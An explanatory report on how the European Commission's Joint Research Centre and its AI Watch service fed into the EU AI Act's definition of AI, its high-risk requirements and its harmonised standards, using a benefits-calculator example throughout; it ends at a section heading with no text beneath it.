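# How the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and AI Watch supported the EU AI Act

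## The JRC, AI Watch and the road to the 2021 proposal

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the European Commission's in-house science service. Its researchers advise the Commission departments that write EU legislation, but they do not make policy. In 2018 the JRC began to build AI Watch, a service for monitoring artificial intelligence in Europe. Over the following years the EU prepared, negotiated and adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. AI Watch says of the law on its home page, "Our scientific input helped to make it possible". It is harder to say how much the input mattered, because the advisers and the drafters both work for the Commission and much of their communication is never published.

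The Commission's digital policy department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), drafted the proposal. The JRC's technical reports carry a notice that they do not imply a policy position of the Commission, whereas a legislative proposal drafted in DG CNECT becomes the Commission's official position once the Commission adopts it. DG CNECT also commissioned a study for the AI Act from outside experts, including consultants from the firm Wavestone. The European Commission published it as *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

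AI Watch grew out of the Commission's first AI strategy. In April 2018 the Commission announced that it would promote the use of AI in the economy, prepare for the social changes AI would bring, and provide a suitable ethical and legal framework. In December 2018 it agreed a Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence with the member states. The job of checking each year how far they had carried out the plan went to AI Watch, which the JRC developed with DG CNECT. In *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report*, Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues (2020) thank DG CNECT officials for having thought of an AI observatory in 2018. AI Watch tracked industrial and research capacity, national AI strategies, technical progress and the use of AI in public services. Representatives of the member states sat on its steering group and commented on early results. AI Watch has since broadened, and now describes itself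 as a "hub for the JRC's scientific research on Artificial Intelligence".

### The AI Act and how the EU makes laws

The AI Act classifies AI by the risk its use creates. It prohibits a few practices, such as subliminal manipulation likely to harm people. High-risk AI systems may go on the market only if they meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. Grozdanovski and De Cooman explain in *Of Hypothesis and Facts* (2022) that, under the 2021 proposal, a system could count as high-risk if it was a safety component in a product that already needed an outside safety check, or if it belonged to one of eight sensitive areas, including education, recruitment, law enforcement and border control. Lighter transparency duties apply to systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators. For most other AI, the proposal offered only voluntary codes of conduct.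 The final Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, supervises these models.

The Commission proposes EU laws of this kind, usually after consulting the public and comparing policy options in an impact assessment. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the proposal on an equal footing. They negotiate a common version, which both must adopt. A regulation such as the AI Act then applies directly in every member state. The Commission published a White Paper with policy options in February 2020 and its proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021, and the Council gave its approval on 21 May 2024. The JRC has no vote at any stage, but before April 2021 it could influence the text through the officials who were drafting it.

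### A definition for counting

In its first year, AI Watch could not count AI companies, patents or research groups across Europe without deciding what qualified as AI, and there was no agreed definition. Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) aimed to provide one in *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*.

To define AI, JRC researchers began by reading 55 documents from 1955 to 2019: 29 policy and institutional reports, 23 research publications and 3 market reports. Most of the definitions they found compared machines with human intelligence. Because human intelligence is itself hard to define or measure, these definitions described an ideal rather than something researchers could count. Still, four features recurred: AI systems perceive their environment, process information, make decisions with some autonomy, and pursue specific goals.

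Samoili and colleagues started from a definition by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of 52 people from universities, industry and civil society whom the Commission had appointed in 2018. The group defined AI systems as human-designed software, and possibly hardware, that pursues a complex goal by perceiving its environment through data, interpreting or reasoning about that data, and choosing the best action. Such systems may follow symbolic rules or learn a numeric model. Samoili and colleagues preferred this definition because it covered more of the recurring features than any other, but they thought it too technical for some purposes and suggested plainer alternatives for company surveys.

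A paragraph of that kind cannot be used as a database query, so the next step was a taxonomy of the field. It has five core domains (reasoning, planning, learning, communication and perception) and three that cut across them (integration and interaction, services, and ethics and philosophy). Samoili and colleagues did not mean it as a rigid classification, because the domains overlap. Machine learning, for instance, is also used in much of computer vision.

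The researchers then compiled a list of keywords for each domain. They searched Scopus, a database of scientific literature, for articles from 2005, 2009 and 2017 that mentioned artificial intelligence. They identified 137 specialised journals that had published such articles and gathered everything those journals published in the three years, about 25,600 articles with 57,850 different keywords. They took the 300 most frequent keywords from each year, removed the generic ones and added terms from companies' descriptions of their own business. They also ran topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on about 64,000 descriptions of research and industrial activity. Outside specialists reviewed the result and pointed out gaps, and the researchers then added terms on subjects such as AI ethics.

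Some keywords, such as "deep learning" and "face recognition", are enough on their own to identify an activity as AI. Others, such as "clustering" and "accountability", count only alongside a core AI term because people also use them outside AI.

All of this was used to find the firms, universities and other organisations active in AI and to describe what they specialise in. Samoili and colleagues did not propose it as the scope of a law, and it would have been poorly suited to that purpose. A wrong keyword match adds one company to a count, but the same mistake in a regulation would place legal duties on that company. It also makes sense for a monitoring service to include scholarship on the philosophy of AI, which no product regulation would cover.

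### Robustness and explainability

Another JRC team was writing with regulation in mind. In *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence*, Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez (2020) wanted to connect the Commission's principles for trustworthy AI with what computer scientists could deliver. Their report came out in January 2020, about five weeks before the White Paper.

Hamon and colleagues started from a weakness of machine learning. A model finds correlations in data, but nothing guarantees that they reflect real causes, and the most complex models are hard for people to inspect. Attackers can exploit this by corrupting the data a model learns from (data poisoning) or by altering an input so that the model gets it wrong (an adversarial example). Opacity also causes legal problems. EU data protection law gives people rights concerning automated decisions about them, including, on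 Hamon and colleagues' reading, the possibility of asking for an explanation. Such a right is hard to use when nobody can say how a system reached its output.

Hamon and colleagues recommended a method for assessing the effects of AI systems on society, modelled on the impact assessments that data protection law already required. They also wanted standard robustness tests to establish the conditions under which a model works reliably, given its type, training data and context of use. They recommended publishing good practice for developers on known vulnerabilities, and said that systems that could harm people's fundamental rights should be explainable by design, so that nobody has to reconstruct an explanation afterwards. They acknowledged that finding effective measures against many of these risks was still an open scientific problem.

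Several of these concerns reappear in the proposal, which required high-risk systems to be robust, secure and transparent enough for their users. This does not show that the proposal took them from the JRC, because the High-Level Expert Group had already included "technical robustness and safety" and "transparency" in its seven requirements for trustworthy AI in April 2019. The JRC's own AI Watch describes the Act's risk-based approach as based on a subset of those seven requirements, which also suggests that the group was the source.

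### The definition in the April 2021 proposal

Article 3(1) of the Commission's proposal defined an AI system as "software that is developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches" in Annex I and that can, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect its surroundings. The Council working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) reproduces this definition.

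Annex I listed the techniques in three groups. The first was machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, as well as deep learning. The second was logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists. The third was statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of revising probabilities as data arrive), and search and optimisation methods. The legislators later dropped the annex and rewrote the definition.

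The main sentence of Article 3(1) comes from the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019, not from AI Watch or the expert group. The phrase about human-defined objectives and the sequence of predictions, recommendations and decisions match the OECD definition word for word. The Commission mainly replaced "machine-based system" with "software" and added "content" to the list of outputs. The article does not mention perception of the environment, which Samoili and colleagues had found in many definitions.

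Annex I comes closer to the AI Watch taxonomy, as a comparison of the two lists shows.

| AI Watch domain (2020) | Subdomains | Nearest entry in Annex I (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Knowledge representation; automated reasoning; common sense reasoning | Logic- and knowledge-based approaches |
| Planning | Planning and scheduling; searching; optimisation | Search and optimisation methods |
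| Learning | Machine learning | Machine learning approaches |
| Communication | Natural language processing | None |
| Perception | Computer vision; audio processing | None |
| Integration and interaction | Multi-agent systems; robotics and automation; connected and automated vehicles | None |
| Services | AI services | None |
| Ethics and philosophy | AI ethics; philosophy of AI | None |

The overlap extends to specific techniques, as both lists include expert systems, reinforcement learning, deep learning and Bayesian methods. But these are standard branches of AI, and anyone listing AI techniques in 2021 would have included most of them. The expert group had also covered both symbolic rules and learned models, and AI Watch built on the group's work, so a common source would explain the similarity as well as direct borrowing would.

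The lists also differ in purpose. Annex I lists only ways of building software, not the abilities and applications that make up the lower half of the taxonomy. It also has nothing like AI Watch's safeguard for ambiguous words. Software that used a statistical method met the first half of the legal definition, even if no one would otherwise have thought of it as AI.

### Was the JRC "instrumental"?

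The JRC claims a larger role than any of this would support. In a timeline of its work, AI Watch states that the JRC played "an instrumental role in informing the terminology and risk classification within the Act". AI Watch's later page *Transparency & oversight*, last updated in November 2025, describes JRC teams advising throughout the process on definitions, cybersecurity, liability and standardisation, but leaves out risk classification. Neither account names a report that changed a particular provision.

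The Commission set out its evidence in its *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the proposal. The chapters that describe the technology, the problems and the case for EU action cite the JRC in three footnotes. One refers readers to the JRC's 2018 report on AI in Europe for the risks of AI. Another cites a study of cybersecurity in self-driving cars that the JRC wrote with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The third, attached to the Commission's remark that the definition of AI is highly contested, refers readers to the AI Watch definition report for an analysis of the alternatives. The main text then gives the OECD's definition and illustrates it with the OECD's diagram of an AI system.

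That third footnote mentions a forthcoming update of the AI Watch report, based on 37 policy reports instead of the earlier 29. The update came out only in October 2021, so the impact assessment contained details of JRC work that would not be published for another six months. Samoili and colleagues also thank two DG CNECT officials for comments on the 2020 report. The two departments were clearly reading each other's drafts, which makes the JRC's claim to have advised on definitions believable, even though the resulting wording came largely from elsewhere.

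The JRC is less prominent in other parts of the same chapters. The European Commission traces the preparatory work to the High-Level Expert Group. A footnote on the evidence for its account of the problems lists consultations, positions of the Parliament and the Council, work by international organisations and "secondary literature", but does not name the JRC. The Commission refers readers to the outside consultants' study for a fuller analysis of fundamental rights. The passage on attacks against AI covers data poisoning and manipulated inputs, which Hamon and colleagues had discussed a year earlier, but its footnotes do not cite their report.

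The evidence is even weaker for the risk classification. The AI Watch taxonomy sorts AI by technique and subject, and contains no levels of risk. Hamon and colleagues reserved explainability by design for systems that might harm fundamental rights, which is a step towards stricter rules for riskier uses, but they didn't list such uses. The Commission had already published a test for high-risk AI in the White Paper of 19 February 2020, eight days before the first AI Watch definition report. Under that test, an application was high-risk if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely and the particular use was also likely to cause them. Germany's Data Ethics Commission had proposed five levels of risk in 2019, from no regulation to a complete ban, and the European Commission describes this scheme in the impact assessment as one of several national initiatives.

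Grozdanovski and De Cooman doubt that any evidence decided the matter. They compared the proposal with the answers to the Commission's consultation on the White Paper, which drew 1,216 respondents in 2020, and with 131 comments on a later outline of the policy options. Only 21.63% of the White Paper respondents agreed with its definition of high risk, and those who wrote free-text answers tended to prefer separate rules for each sector to a single law. The Commission kept its approach and proposed a single law. Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude that the Commission had largely settled its policy beforehand and used the consultations to confirm it.

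Their figures support a weaker conclusion than that. About 63% of respondents gave no answer on the definition and only 4.52% disagreed with it, so more than four in five of those who took a clear side were in favour. Respondents also preferred concentrating the rules on high-risk systems, by 37.66% to 27.22%, and the Commission followed that preference. The preference for sectoral rules is the stronger part of the case. Consultation replies are opinions, and a study of them cannot show whether technical advice from the JRC reached the drafters. It does give a reason to look for the origin of the risk classification in the White Paper, published over a year before the proposal.

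After April 2021 the proposed law began to shape the JRC's work. In October 2021 the JRC published its second definition report, *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, which added the proposal's legal definition to the definitions it reviewed. AI Watch did not adopt that definition for its own monitoring. The JRC said it still needed an operational definition to mark out the field it was measuring, and it kept its taxonomy and keywords for that purpose.

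## Definitions and high-risk requirements in the negotiations, 2021 to 2024

The Council and the Parliament both rewrote the definition of an AI system that the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The definition matters for borderline programs, such as software that a welfare office might use to calculate housing benefit. A clerk enters a household's income, rent and number of children, and the software calculates the amount due using rules that officials have taken from the benefits legislation. The software has learned nothing from data, but it determines how much money people receive, and the Act's list of high-risk areas includes essential services. The Act applies to the software only if it counts as an AI system, in which case its developer may have to meet requirements on documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity.

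### From a list of techniques to the ability to infer

Under the Commission's proposal, the calculator was arguably AI because Annex I included expert systems. Ruschemeier (2023), in *AI as a challenge for legal regulation*, concluded that the article and the annex together covered almost every computer program. Much of this breadth came from the annex's entry for statistical, search and optimisation methods. Trincado Castán (2024) explains in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* that almost any kind of software relies on such methods.

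The Council wanted to distinguish AI from more classical software. In the position it adopted in December 2022, it deleted Annex I and required an AI system to infer how to achieve its objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It also added a recital, a passage in the preamble that helps readers interpret the articles, which excluded systems that used rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", such as a calculator. Two further recitals kept statistical methods in the text by placing logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation under the two remaining families of techniques. On Trincado Castán's reading, these methods counted as AI only when a developer used them to build a machine learning or knowledge-based system.

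In June 2023 the Parliament removed techniques from the definition and moved closer to the OECD's 2019 wording. It defined an AI system as any machine-based system that worked with "varying levels of autonomy" and generated outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Parliament did not require inference or adopt the Council's exclusion of human-written rules. The calculator arguably qualified again because it produces an amount without further human help. A recital said that the definition should rest on learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities, but the article itself mentioned none of these. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had suggested a much narrower definition in a draft opinion, covering machine learning and optimisation but not logic-based systems.

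The Parliament also replaced "human-defined" objectives with "explicit or implicit" ones. Some critics thought this invited science-fiction scenarios in which machines have aims of their own. Trincado Castán gives a more ordinary reading with the example of a self-driving car, whose explicit objective is to drive from one place to another and whose implicit objectives include not hitting pedestrians.

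On 8 November 2023, a month before the negotiators reached a political agreement, the OECD revised its definition. The revision included three elements that had already appeared in the EU drafts: "content" as an output, from the Commission's text; inference, from the Council's; and explicit or implicit objectives, from the Parliament's. It also mentioned adaptiveness after deployment. The final Article 3(1) follows the revised definition almost word for word.

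| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | Software | System | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Techniques | Listed in Annex I | Machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches | None | None in the article; a recital names the Council's two families |
| Autonomy | In a recital only | "Elements of autonomy" | "Varying levels of autonomy" | "Varying levels of autonomy" |
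| Objectives | Human-defined | A given set | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Must infer | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Optional |
| "Content" as an output | Yes | Yes | In a recital, as a kind of prediction | Yes |
| The benefits calculator | Arguably covered | Excluded by a recital | Arguably covered | Excluded by a recital |

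Recital 12 of the AI Act restored the Council's exclusion of systems based only on human-written rules, but it also lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which "infer from encoded knowledge", among the techniques used to build AI. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding in themselves. A benefits calculator that works through a fixed series of sums is outside the definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a calculator that stores the benefit rules as a body of knowledge and uses a reasoning program to work out which of them apply to a family, even if both calculators always produce the same amount.

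### The case for a broad definition and the case for a narrow one

Renda and Engler (2023), in *What's in a name?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, argued for a broad definition of AI during the negotiations, mainly because simple programs can do serious harm. A mistake in someone's records can lead to a bad outcome in even the most basic automated process, and researchers have found racial and gender bias in computer programs dating back to the 1970s. A simple formula is also as opaque as a neural network to the person it affects if nobody discloses or explains it. All three points apply to the benefits calculator.

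Renda and Engler also worried that if the Act covered only machine learning, a developer could avoid it by training a model and then translating it into step-by-step code. Many products combine learned models with hand-written rules, so a narrow definition would leave their makers unsure which parts the law covered. A broader definition would also be more likely to cover future techniques.

Renda and Engler rejected the objection that a broad definition would regulate far too much software, because the proposal had two filters. Annex I limited the techniques covered, and the strict requirements applied only to high-risk uses, which the Commission put at less than 10% of AI systems. The annex was a weak filter if Ruschemeier was right about its reach. The risk classification was stronger because it would exempt most ordinary software from the requirements, however broad the definition was.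 But it would not exempt ordinary software used in a sensitive area, such as the calculator, so the definition matters a great deal for these programs. Renda and Engler proposed letting an AI Office work with sectoral regulators to specify which techniques and applications were high-risk in each context.

Supporters of a narrow definition, whose arguments Trincado Castán collects, held that the Act should deal with what is new about AI. Machine learning systems can behave unpredictably, and even their developers may be unable to explain a result. With a rule-based payment calculator, by contrast, officials can find the rule that produced a wrong payment. Estimates of the cost of compliance ran from about €5,000 to €400,000, although their precision is disputed. Small companies making conventional software would be most affected. A narrower scope would also let supervisors examine each covered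 system more closely.

Some on this side wanted to cover only machine learning. Others replied that knowledge-based systems could be just as dangerous, because their plausible explanations may persuade people to follow bad advice.

Both sides have a point about the calculator. Renda and Engler focus on the harm to the claimant, which is the same whatever technique the software uses. Supporters of the narrow view are concerned with how hard the harm is to foresee and trace, and both are easier with hand-written rules. The final text is closer to the narrow view on purely rule-based programs, but it avoids a closed list of techniques.

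### Four terms and a drafter among the authors

Three JRC researchers wrote a paper on this vocabulary with Gabriele Mazzini, a Commission official who had worked on the proposal. Fernández Llorca, Gómez and colleagues compared how the Commission, Council and Parliament texts used the terms "AI system", "general-purpose AI system", "foundation model" and "generative AI". They wanted definitions that both AI experts and lawyers could understand. They treated "AI system" as the central term, connected it to the changing definition of a general-purpose AI system, and distinguished a system from a model.

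"Foundation model" was the most difficult of the four terms to define. Researchers commonly use it for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, but this does not specify how broad the data must be or how many tasks are enough. Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that the most appropriate definition would be based on a model's general-purpose capabilities, measured with standardised evaluation methods. A regulator could then use test results to check whether a model performs well across many tasks, but the definition would depend on agreement about which tests to use and what score to require.

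They saw less need for a separate category of generative AI, because a definition of AI system that lists "content" among its outputs already covers systems that write text or make images. They also warned against treating generative AI and foundation models as the same thing, because not all generative AI is based on foundation models. A small model trained only to compose melodies, for example, generates content but can do little else.

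The final Act matches the position of Fernández Llorca and colleagues on both points, at least in part. It keeps "content" in Article 3(1), whereas the Parliament had moved it to a recital. It also replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which it defines by significant generality and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is based on capabilities, as they recommended, but it does not specify a standardised test.

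The distinction between a model and a system remains unsettled. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, many of which merely described a model as part of a system. They note that the Act defines general-purpose AI models without a clear definition of an AI model to build on. For today's neural networks, they propose defining the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and the system as the model plus other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Sun and colleagues say that Fernández Llorca and colleagues raised the distinction but did not discuss the boundary in detail.

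Mazzini's part in the paper makes it harder to say who influenced whom. A European Angel Summit speaker biography describes him as team leader for the AI Act in DG CNECT and says that he "designed and co-drafted" the proposal and co-authored the 2020 White Paper. IESE Insight, a business school publication, calls him the Act's "chief architect and lead author". However, according to Berlucchi in *AI Act, Europe and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, the DG CNECT director Lucilla Sioli led the work on the Act. A question tabled in the European Parliament, *Fears and regrets expressed by Gabriele Mazzini about the Artificial Intelligence Act*, reports Mazzini as saying that the regulatory bar may have been set too high.

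The paper is therefore good evidence that JRC researchers and a leading drafter worked on these terms together. It is weaker evidence that the JRC's ideas changed the law, since some of those ideas may have been Mazzini's own. Its date does not settle whether they did. The paper analyses the drafts from before the political agreement of December 2023, but the JRC's catalogue dates it July 2026, and Sun and colleagues, writing in March 2026, cite it as a 2025 work.

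### The Commission's guidelines on the definition

The Act required the Commission to explain how to apply Article 3(1), which defines an AI system. The Commission approved draft guidelines on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them on 29 July as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission says it took account of a stakeholder consultation and the views of the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The guidelines' footnotes cite the OECD and an international standard, but not the JRC.

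The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements, which need not all be present both while developers build a system and while people use it. The calculator easily meets most of them:

1. It is machine-based, since it consists of software running on hardware. The Commission interprets this element broadly enough to include quantum computers.
2. It has some autonomy. A system qualifies if it generates an output by itself from inputs that a person has typed in.
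3. It does not adapt after deployment, but it does not have to, because the Act says only that an AI system "may" do so.
4. It has an explicit objective, which is to compute the correct amount. The Commission separates such internal objectives from the intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider designed the system.
5. It must infer how to generate its outputs. This is where the calculator is likely to fail.
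6. Its output is a decision, or a recommendation if an official reviews it first. The other two types are predictions and content. The Commission notes that content could technically count as a series of predictions or decisions, but the Act lists it separately because generative AI is so widespread.
7. Its output influences a physical or virtual environment. Here that would be the payment system.

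For the fifth element, the Commission accepts both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that allow a system to infer. It then describes four kinds of software that may fall outside the definition: systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics such as those in a traditional chess program, and simple prediction systems. Basic data processing follows fixed, human-programmed rules without learning, reasoning or modelling, as a calculator does. A simple prediction system might forecast next month's benefit claims from the average of past months. The Commission excludes such a system even though it may technically use machine learning.

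The boundary is less clear for expert systems. In its guidelines, the Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI because they draw conclusions about a patient from knowledge that doctors have encoded. It later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" that rely on predefined rules, without explaining how these differ from the early systems. A benefits office could not be sure whether an expert-system version of its calculator would be exempt.

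Lawyers and bioengineers at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa had similar difficulties applying the draft guidelines to robotic knee and ankle prostheses. In *The AI system Definition under the AI Act, a New Nomen Rosae?*, Rossi, Gennari and colleagues describe how the lawyers interpreted the text and then checked their reading with the engineers in about ten hours of workshops. The two groups agreed that an algorithm that detects ground contact when a signal passes a threshold set by the user would be rule-based and fall outside the Act. But the prosthesis also has a control layer that uses a model trained on data from healthy people, and they had not yet determined whether the whole device was an AI system.

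Rossi and colleagues mainly criticise the exclusions for relying on words with no standard technical meaning, such as "simple", "basic" and "traditional". The exclusion for simple prediction systems depends on "performance", which could mean either a system's accuracy or its behaviour, and the Commission gives no threshold. They also find the account of basic data processing circular, because it excludes from AI systems that do not use AI techniques, but they accept that the Commission's examples, such as spreadsheets and database software, make that exclusion reasonably clear in practice. Their study is preliminary and covers one type of device, but the terms they criticise remained in the version adopted in July.

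### Changes to the high-risk rules

Both legislators also narrowed the high-risk category. The proposal treated every system on its list of sensitive uses as high-risk. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a summary of the legislative process, the Council excluded systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. The Parliament required a "significant risk" and, in some cases, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. A calculator that sets people's benefits, if it counted as AI, would probably have remained high-risk under either version, because an error could leave a family unable to pay rent.

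The JRC says its research in this period clarified transparency criteria, cybersecurity requirements and compliance standards for high-risk systems. In the final Act, Article 13 covers transparency towards the organisations that use a system, and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The April 2021 proposal already contained requirements on these subjects, so research from 2021 to 2023 came too late to be the reason they were included. It could have affected their details or helped people understand what they meant in practice.

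*EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, reports that an amendment published in July 2026 postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

### The JRC's account of the talks

In *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?*, published on 9 April 2026, the Joint Research Centre (JRC) says that it helped policymakers define the terms "AI system", "general-purpose AI", "foundation models" and "generative AI". It says this work led its scientists to "step in with their expertise" at some of the most critical stages of the negotiations between the three institutions. It does not identify those stages, or any meeting or amendment in which its advice made a difference.

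*Unpacking the path to trust and excellence* (Rodriguez Müller, André and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief published on the same day, divides EU AI policy into phases of exploration, transition and maturation. Three of the brief's nine authors, Fernández Llorca, Gómez and Ignacio Sanchez, also wrote the paper on terminology with Mazzini, so the two are not independent accounts of the JRC's work. King & Spalding's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), a law firm's analysis for companies outside the EU, finds little self-criticism in the brief, but quotes the brief's admission that "only implementation can answer empirical questions" about matters such as how the burden of compliance varies with firm size.

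Some published work supports the JRC's account. The JRC published *Glossary of human-centric artificial intelligence* (Estévez Almenzar, Fernández Llorca and colleagues, 2022) while the Council and Parliament were working on their positions. The terminology paper covers the same four concepts that the JRC says it helped to define, and Mazzini's involvement shows that JRC researchers had direct contact with the Commission's drafting team. The Commission also took part in the three-way negotiations, where its officials could have used unpublished JRC advice. The JRC therefore probably advised on the terms. But the changes to Article 3(1) can be traced to the Council, the Parliament and the OECD without assuming that the JRC proposed any of them.

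## Technical standards for high-risk systems, 2021 to 2026

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are brief. Article 15, for example, requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure and no way of measuring it. Suppose the benefits office replaces its calculator with a model, trained on past claims, that estimates whether a household is entitled to help. The model learns from data, so it is an AI system, and using it to decide on benefits makes it high-risk. The developer needs to know how to test the model and how many wrong refusals are too many. The EU leaves much of this detail to technical standards, which the JRC has studied since 2021.

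### How a harmonised standard works

Since 1985 the EU has limited many of its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical details to European standards. Two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), develop these standards for the AI Act. Their members are national standards bodies, which appoint the experts who write the drafts. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21.

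A harmonised standard begins with a request from the Commission, which specifies the legal requirements to cover. JTC 21 then writes a draft. Anyone with an interest can comment on the complete draft in a public enquiry, and the members of CEN and CENELEC vote on the final text. Commission officials then use a checklist to assess it, including whether its tests are reproducible and whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements.

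Publication gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. If the developer of the benefits model follows a published standard on accuracy, the authorities must presume that the model meets the Act's accuracy requirement. They can still challenge the model's compliance, but they then bear the burden of proof, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. A developer may also ignore the standard and prove compliance in another way. The Parliament or a member state can object to a published standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference to it.

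### What existing standards cover

CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards instead of writing their own, so JRC researchers looked at which ones would suit the Act. In a 2021 landscape report for AI Watch, Nativi and De Nigris mapped existing AI standards to the requirements in the Commission's proposal. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023) then examined the standards that JTC 21 was considering. It found that the international standards partly covered the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 already planned European standards for many of the gaps. It also pointed to other existing standards and suggested additions to the scope of future ones.

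In October 2024, two months after the Act entered into force, the JRC published *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief by Soler Garrido and six co-authors. It draws on the 2023 analysis and covers the ten areas in which the Commission had requested standards.

| Area | Relevant international work in 2024 | What the Act also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Standards centred on the organisation's objectives | Attention to harm to people; tests showing that safeguards work |
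| Data governance and quality | Partial coverage | Data measures tied to the system's risks; criteria for representative, correct and complete data |
| Record keeping | None named | A minimum set of information to log; rules for planning and testing the logs |
| Transparency | A forthcoming classification of transparency information | Information about risks to people, in a form users can understand |
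| Human oversight | None named | Rules for choosing oversight measures and testing them, with people where necessary |
| Accuracy | Drafts for some types of system, such as language processing | General rules for choosing measures and thresholds |
| Robustness | Techniques for some types of system | General rules for choosing safeguards and test conditions |
| Cybersecurity | The ISO/IEC 27000 family, for the underlying IT | Protection against attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning |
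| Quality management | ISO/IEC 42001, with some useful clauses | Coverage of the product's whole life, including monitoring after sale |
| Conformity assessment | General principles for assessing products | Procedures for AI; criteria for the competence of assessors |

### Harm to people and harm to the organisation

The JRC described six qualities that the standards should have. Existing international standards fall short most clearly on the meaning of risk, because they tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using the AI. Suppose the benefits model wrongly refuses some families. The office saves money, and if few of the families appeal, it may hardly notice the mistakes. Managers who judge risk by the office's objectives, such as keeping to its budget, could rate the problem as minor. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so the developer must count the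 harm to a family that cannot pay its rent, even if the welfare of claimants is not one of the office's objectives.

The JRC also wanted the standards to cover the AI product itself, from the first design to monitoring and updates after release, because a company can have orderly procedures and still release a bad model. The standards should contain requirements, since a document that only offers recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. Compliance should be verifiable, but the JRC warned that too many requirements, especially abstract ones, would do more harm than good.

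The same core requirements should apply across sectors, with additional ones for particular types of system where necessary. This limits how specific a standard can be, because one accuracy threshold would not suit benefits, recruitment and medical devices alike. The JRC therefore expected the standard to set rules for choosing and justifying a measure and a threshold.

If the benefits model decides 950 of 1,000 claims correctly, it is 95% accurate whether the 50 mistakes are all payments to people who are not entitled, which cost the office money, or all refusals to families who are entitled. A measure designed around harm to people would count the wrongful refusals separately. Under the kind of standard the JRC described, the developer would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable and justify that number.

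Many existing standards do not address generative AI, but the JRC wanted the new ones to cover it where a high-risk system uses a general-purpose model as a component. It also wanted a small number of core standards that refer to one another, because the requirements overlap. Data poisoning, for instance, is a problem for both data quality and cybersecurity. JTC 21's overview of its work listed 37 activities at the time.

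### The first harmonised standard

Article 17 requires the developer of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, with documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI. The JRC thought a European standard could refer to some of the international standard's technical and organisational clauses. But a standard for Article 17 would also have to focus on the risks the Act addresses and cover the product's whole life.

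The Commission came to a similar view, ruling that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for Article 17 because the two differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. The JRC's work may have contributed. JRC researchers had published the point that international standards focus on organisations' objectives in the 2023 analysis, before the AI Office held a webinar on the Act's approach to risk in May 2024. The 2024 brief cites that analysis for this point. However, it cites the webinar, not the JRC's own work, for the mismatch between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act, and the Commission does not credit the JRC in its account of the ruling.

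JTC 21 wrote a new standard, EN 18286. *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, an article on the German data protection site Dr. Datenschutz, dates it to the summer of 2026. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, says the Commission announced on 19 October that it had published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The developer of the benefits model can therefore rely on EN 18286 for quality management. The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so the developer still has no harmonised standard for choosing an accuracy threshold.

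### Missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

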